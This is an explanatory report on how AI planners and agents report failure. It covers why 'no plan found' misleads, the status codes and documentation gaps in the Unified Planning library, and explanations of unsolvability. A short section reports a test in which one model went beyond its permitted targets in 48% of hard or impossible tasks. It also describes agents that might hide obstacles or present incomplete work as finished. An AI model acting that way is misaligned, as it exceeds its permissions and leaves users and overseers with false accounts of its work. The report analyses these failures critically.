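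Once o4-mini could run Python, it solved the five-pair puzzle, typically with a breadth-first search. It also solved a puzzle with 20 pairs and a boat for four, after its own simulation exposed an error in its first method. GPT-4o with the same tools solved the small puzzles too, but it returned an invalid solution to the large one and did not detect the error. Running code matters even more when the answer is that no solution exists. If a model writes a correct breadth-first search and runs it on six pairs until the queue is empty, the answer "impossible" does not depend on the model's judgement.

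### Agents that go out of bounds

An agent that doesn't accept that a task is impossible may look for a way around the limits set on it. In September 2026, OpenAI's publication *GPT-6 Astra* described a test of whether models go beyond their permitted targets when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI designed the test after a security incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Without the safeguards OpenAI adds for ordinary use, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond those targets in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none.

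This is a large improvement in behaviour, but the test does not measure whether an agent recognises that a task is impossible. An agent could stay within bounds and still keep trying until its budget runs out, or present an incomplete result as finished. It could also respond sensibly to an obstacle, such as a missing file, but not report it, leaving the user unaware that part of the task was blocked.

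## What should a failure report tell users and overseers?

An agent that works around a missing file without mentioning it hides the obstacle from its user. A planner that prints only "no plan found" reports the failure but not the reason, which usually determines what the user should do next.

### Why "no plan found" misleads

The argument rests on three premises:

1. People and programs act on a planner's report.
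2. The right action depends on why the planner returned no plan.
3. The words "no plan found" are the same for several different causes.

If two causes of failure call for different actions but produce the same message, anyone who sees only the message must respond to both in the same way, and will be wrong in at least one case. This is true even if they read the message carefully and the planner has no bugs.

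There is good evidence that both people and programs act on a planner's answer about whether a plan exists. Bäckström and colleagues mention support systems in which a human operator makes the plans and uses the planner only to find out whether one exists. Rudra (2025), in *Error msg and mutex response parsing for failed plans*, describes robotics software that generates planning tasks automatically, and asks whether Unified Planning can return more than a status when a task fails, such as the combination of facts that caused the failure.

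The second premise has exceptions. If a warehouse assigns a human driver to every delivery that the planner fails to solve, the cause of the failure doesn't matter. But the cause matters for the following three decisions.

Misreading a failure report can lead someone to give up an achievable goal. A search limited to three actions finds no plan for the parcel task. A manager who takes this to mean "impossible" may cancel the delivery, although a fourth action would have completed it. Such mistakes could be common. In the earlier example of a planner with a 35% miss rate, 76% of the timeouts were on tasks that had a plan.

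In the building with a detour through D and E, an operator may suspend the safety rule because a search limited to four actions found no safe plan. The robot then carries the parcel through B, although a safe plan with five actions exists.

**Users may spend more computation on an impossible task.** Without the detour, the safety rule makes the task unsolvable. A user who assumes that the planner needs more time might double the limit after each failure, from one hour up to 32. A SAT-based planner with no bound on plan length would run for all 63 hours without an answer, while an exhaustive search would have finished after examining four states.

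In the first two cases, the user mistakes an inconclusive result for a proof. In the third, the user may have made the opposite mistake and treated a proof as inconclusive. So neither always assuming the worst nor always trying again solves the problem.

### When "no plan" is good news

In penetration testing, security experts look for weaknesses in a computer system by attacking it with its owner's permission. A planner can search for these attacks. The facts describe which machines the attacker controls, the actions are known ways of breaking into another machine, and the goal might be access to a customer database. A plan is a complete attack. Bäckström and colleagues note that testers consider a system safe if there is no plan for intrusion.

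Someone waiting for a delivery plan has a reason to question the answer "no plan", but the owner of a network being tested for attacks hopes for that answer and has little reason to ask whether the planner finished. Suppose the 1,000 tasks in the 24% example were networks, and the testing software reported every timeout as "no attack found". It would pass 415 networks, including 315 with an attack plan that the planner missed. A shorter time limit would make even more networks pass, and a planner that crashed immediately would pass them all.

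Secure networks are hard for a planner, because it can confirm that a network is secure only by proving that the attack task is unsolvable. The standard planners that Bäckström and colleagues tested on six unsolvable tasks mostly ran out of time or memory. A tester should therefore expect timeouts on secure networks as well as on large insecure ones. Even a proof covers only the attacks in the model, so the owner needs to know which attacks the tester included.

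The same reversal occurs whenever the goal describes something that must never happen. *Planning Task Shielding* gives the example of an approval procedure in which no application should be both approved and escalated for review. Starting with submitted documents and concerns about the client, a planner finds that completing the application, escalating it, and then approving it directly leads to this state. Someone then has to change the procedure, for instance by requiring proof that the client is safe before direct approval.

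One of the automatic repair methods in *Planning Task Shielding* tries such changes and calls a planner after each. If the planner finds another plan, the method uses it to choose the next change. If the modified task is unsolvable, the repair is complete. A program that treated a timeout as "unsolvable" could therefore report a faulty procedure as repaired. This would be more likely the harder the remaining fault was to find.

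Unified Planning's *Operation Modes* describes a function that relies on the same distinction. The function turns a task with several agents into a single-agent task that is unsolvable exactly when the original is robust.

### How Unified Planning reports a failure

Micheli, Bit-Monnot and colleagues (2025) report that the Unified Planning library gives access to more than 40 planners, which it calls engines. The library is a good test of current practice because its designers separated the causes of failure. The table lists all nine status values in Unified Planning's source code. A result is "definitive" if it can't be improved.

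| Status | Meaning | Definitive? | Listed in *Operation Modes*? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOLVED_OPTIMALLY | Best possible plan found | Yes | Yes |
| SOLVED_SATISFICING | Valid plan found | Sometimes | Yes |
| UNSOLVABLE_PROVEN | No plan exists | Yes | Yes |
| UNSOLVABLE_INCOMPLETELY | No plan found, but one may exist | No | **No** |
| TIMEOUT | Out of time | No | Yes |
| MEMOUT | Out of memory | No | Yes |
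| INTERNAL_ERROR | The planner failed | No | Yes |
| UNSUPPORTED_PROBLEM | The planner can't handle this kind of task | No | **No** |
| INTERMEDIATE | A result from a run that is still going on | No | Yes |

The third column is right that a negative answer is definitive only if it comes with a proof. The "sometimes" looks like a programming error. The code treats an ordinary valid plan as definitive only if the task also asks for a good plan. But a better plan might still exist in that case, and a comment in the code suggests that the programmers meant the opposite.

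The file also contains a check that rejects contradictory results, such as "unsolvable" together with a plan. Python would run the check automatically if it were named `__post_init__`, but it is named `__post__init`, so it runs only if other code calls it.

**Gaps between actions.** The library downgrades UNSOLVABLE_PROVEN to UNSOLVABLE_INCOMPLETELY if the planner requires larger gaps between actions than the task does. If the planner allows smaller gaps than the task does, a proof of unsolvability stands, because the planner has considered every plan the task allows and more. But it may return a plan whose gaps are too small, in which case the library discards the plan and again reports UNSOLVABLE_INCOMPLETELY. The same status can therefore mean that the planner found no plan, or that it found one the user might be able to repair by moving its actions slightly further apart.

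**Documentation.** Users would look up these values in *Operation Modes*, but the page omits the one that means "no plan found, but one may exist". It also describes the basic planning function as returning a plan or declaring the task unsolvable. Micheli and colleagues' description, "a plan or a failure response", is more accurate. Fast Downward's developers discussed a similar question in 2018. One of them suggested explaining the exit codes in the source code and linking to it from the documentation. Helmert objected that users can normally expect such explanations in the documentation itself, and that there should be a good reason for making them read the code instead.

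Each planner needs an adapter, code that connects it to the Unified Planning library and chooses the status to report. *Source code for unified_planning.engines.mixins.oneshot_planner* shows that the library's standard `solve` function passes this status on without checking it. If an adapter returns UNSOLVABLE_PROVEN for an incomplete search, the user gets a report that no plan exists, which the search did not prove.

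Unified Planning's official tutorial, *Planner Integration*, shows how easily a planner can return a misleading value. Its example planner adds random actions until it reaches the goal. If it reaches its maximum number of tries first, it returns TIMEOUT, even though no time limit has expired. It also ignores any time limit the user sets, without giving the warning that the library's instructions ask for.

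The tutorial then gives this planner up to five tries at a problem where a robot only has to move from one location to another. The program prints "No plan found!" for every status except SOLVED_SATISFICING. The published run found the one-step plan, but the chance that all five tries miss it is between 3% and 24%, depending on whether the library has already removed moves from a location to itself.

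The Unified Planning library's page on its Fast Downward adapter has a similar example, which prints the plan if the status is SOLVED_SATISFICING and "No plan found." otherwise. It prints that message after a proof that no plan exists, a timeout or a crash, and would also print it for SOLVED_OPTIMALLY, which means the planner has found an optimal plan. These are only teaching examples, but programmers often start by copying such code.

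Robot software has the same weakness. *Struct PlannerStatus*, part of the documentation for the widely used robotics platform ROS, lists ten values that a motion planner can return, including TIMEOUT and INFEASIBLE. A programmer can also convert the value to true or false. TIMEOUT and INFEASIBLE then both become false, while exact and approximate solutions both become true. L2P and up4ros, the two programs described at the start, also reduce the planner's answer to success or failure.

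### What an adequate report contains

A failure report should let the reader tell which action is appropriate. For that it needs five things:

- **The claim.** Either no plan exists, or none exists within a stated bound, or the planner found none and the question is open.
- **The model and rules.** This includes the version of the task description, any safety rules, and any changes that software made to the task before the search. One of Unified Planning's transformations, for example, replaces actions that take time with instantaneous ones, and *Operation Modes* warns that the new task has fewer solutions. A proof that the new task is unsolvable does not settle the original.
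- **Bounds and resources.** The reader needs the limits on time, memory and plan length, how much of each the planner used, and whether any of them cut the search short.
- **The method's guarantee.** The report should state whether the search can miss plans. After a timeout, it also helps to know how often the planner solves similar tasks within the same limit.
- **The certificate, if there is one,** and the program that checked it. Eriksson (2019) calls this kind of evidence a witness.

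For the two failures of the parcel example, the reports could look like this:

| | Search with at most three actions | Exhaustive search with the safety rule |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | No plan has three actions or fewer. A longer plan may exist. | No plan of any length exists in this model. |
| Model and rules | Rooms A, B and C in a row; only the robot moves the parcel; no safety rule | The same rooms and robot; the robot may enter B only with an empty gripper |
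| Bounds and resources | The limit of three actions stopped the search. It had reached seven states and left two unexplored: the robot in C holding the parcel, and the robot and parcel both in B. | No limit cut the search short. It explored all four reachable states. |
| Guarantee | Finds any plan within the limit | Tries every applicable action and discards only repeated states |
| Certificate | None | In every reachable state, the parcel lies in A, or the robot is in A holding it. No action leads out of this set. |

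The first report nearly gives the solution, since the robot is already in C with the parcel and only has to drop it. The second shows that a higher limit would not help, and that someone has to change the rule or the building for the delivery to happen. It also lets a colleague who knows of another door notice that the model omits it.

An overseer, such as a safety officer who must approve any exception to the rule, should ask for both the second report and a valid plan for the task without the rule, to confirm that an exception would help. If a language-model agent called the planner, the officer should see the planner's report as well as the agent's summary of it.

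At least one software project has adopted similar requirements. *ADR 0018* (2026) is a design document for a tool that uses several kinds of solver to check whether students meet academic requirements. It distinguishes a solver's "unknown" from gaps in the academic records and requires a reason for every unknown result. A student can ask for a missing grade to be entered, but can do nothing about a solver that ran out of time. The document also requires any claim that something is infeasible within certain bounds to state those bounds.

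*ADR 0018* considered treating a timeout as "requirement not met", which would make the tool look more decisive, but rejected this as mathematically unsound. A solver's refutation of a formula does not automatically count as "not met" either, since the formula may leave out part of the requirements. The document sets out a design and contains no evidence of how students respond to it.

### Explaining why no plan exists

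A program can check a certificate with thousands of parts, but most people would learn little from reading one. Sreedharan, Srivastava and colleagues developed explanations meant for people in *Why Can't You Do That HAL?* They assume that someone who is surprised that a task is impossible has usually overlooked a detail of the task or can't work out its consequences.

In one of their examples, a rover has to collect a rock sample and a soil sample, but rough ground blocks the way to the rock. The person supervising it has a less detailed map and can't see why the rover reports that the task is impossible. The method produces an explanation in three steps:

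1. It removes details from the task and looks for the smallest amount of detail that must be put back to make the task unsolvable. Here, that is the information about which paths the rover can use.
2. It goes back to a simpler version that still has plans and finds subgoals that every plan for that version must achieve, in order. One of them is to reach the rock.
3. It restores the detail and looks for the first subgoal that is now out of reach.

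The explanation is then that the rover can't get to the rock because some paths are impassable. For the parcel task, it would be that the robot has to carry the parcel through B, which the safety rule forbids.

Sreedharan and colleagues tested such explanations in two studies with paid online participants. Each participant read a dialogue in which Alice asks why a package can't travel by another route, and chose the answer that Bob should give. In the first study, the choices were the unreachable subgoal, the subgoal with one example of a failed plan, and a list of three failed plans. Of 39 valid responses, 95% chose one of the two shorter answers, and 51% chose the subgoal alone.

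Participants in the second study chose between the subgoal, the subgoal with a failed plan, and a failed plan alone. About 75% of the 60 valid responses favoured an answer that included the subgoal, and 44% favoured the subgoal with a failed plan. Random answers would have included the subgoal 67% of the time, since two of the three choices did. With so few participants, this difference could easily be due to chance. The preference for short answers in the first study is much clearer, since random answers would have given 67% there too.

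Both studies measured which explanation people liked. They did not test whether an explanation helped participants understand the obstacle or make better decisions, which matters more for the argument about misleading reports. The participants also judged a conversation between two people about a delivery and had no task of their own at stake.

How much an explanation simplifies depends on the task. Sreedharan and colleagues counted the places in the task description that a user would have to learn about. For a set of satellite tasks, the average fell from 43.6 for the full description to 6 for the explanation. For a set of purchasing tasks with too few resources, it fell only from 881 to 843, still too many for a useful explanation. Average computing times ranged from eight seconds to 34 minutes.

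The method assumes that the system can already determine whether a task is unsolvable, so it can't explain a timeout. It also tests each subgoal by solving another planning task. If a program counted a timeout in one of these tests as "unreachable", it would give a convincing reason for an impossibility that doesn't exist, which could mislead a user more than a bare "no plan found".

Sarwar has developed explanations for hybrid systems, where no general method can decide whether a plan exists. The approach is to look for a set of constraints that can't all hold together but could if any one were removed. If the analysis covers only plans up to a certain length, the explanation has to include that limit, because a longer plan may avoid the conflict.

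### Objections

Users who get a plan want nothing more, but some who don't get one ask why, as Trappmann and Rudra did. fortiss' *Improve the solver feedback for "unknown" solution states (no solution)* (2019), a request to the developers of an engineering tool, asks them to tell users when the solver found nothing but did not prove the task unsolvable, instead of failing silently. A sensible compromise is to show the claim in one sentence and keep the rest of the report available for users who want it, because they can't recover details that the software has thrown away.

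An honest failure report doesn't require a proof that no plan exists, which often takes too much computation to produce. "The planner found no plan in 30 minutes, and one may exist" is adequate and takes no extra computation. Much of the other information takes little. For example, to report whether a limit cut the search short, a program only has to record the first time it discards a state because of that limit. Users can reserve certificates for the results that matter most.

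A failure report can start with which of the three possible claims it is making, which is enough for the reader to choose between giving up, raising a limit and trying another method. The more technical causes can appear underneath for whoever maintains the system. Showing every category at once could confuse people, since even Unified Planning's own documentation omits two of its nine categories, and its example programs merge most of the rest.

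The wording matters at least as much as the number of categories. A help page from Linköping University explains that the planner YAHSP3 may stop with the message "Start or End has been removed..." The planner removes actions that can't contribute to a plan, and internally it represents the initial state and the goal as actions too. Removing either one means the planner has determined that the task is unsolvable, but a user who doesn't know how it works would probably take the message for a crash.
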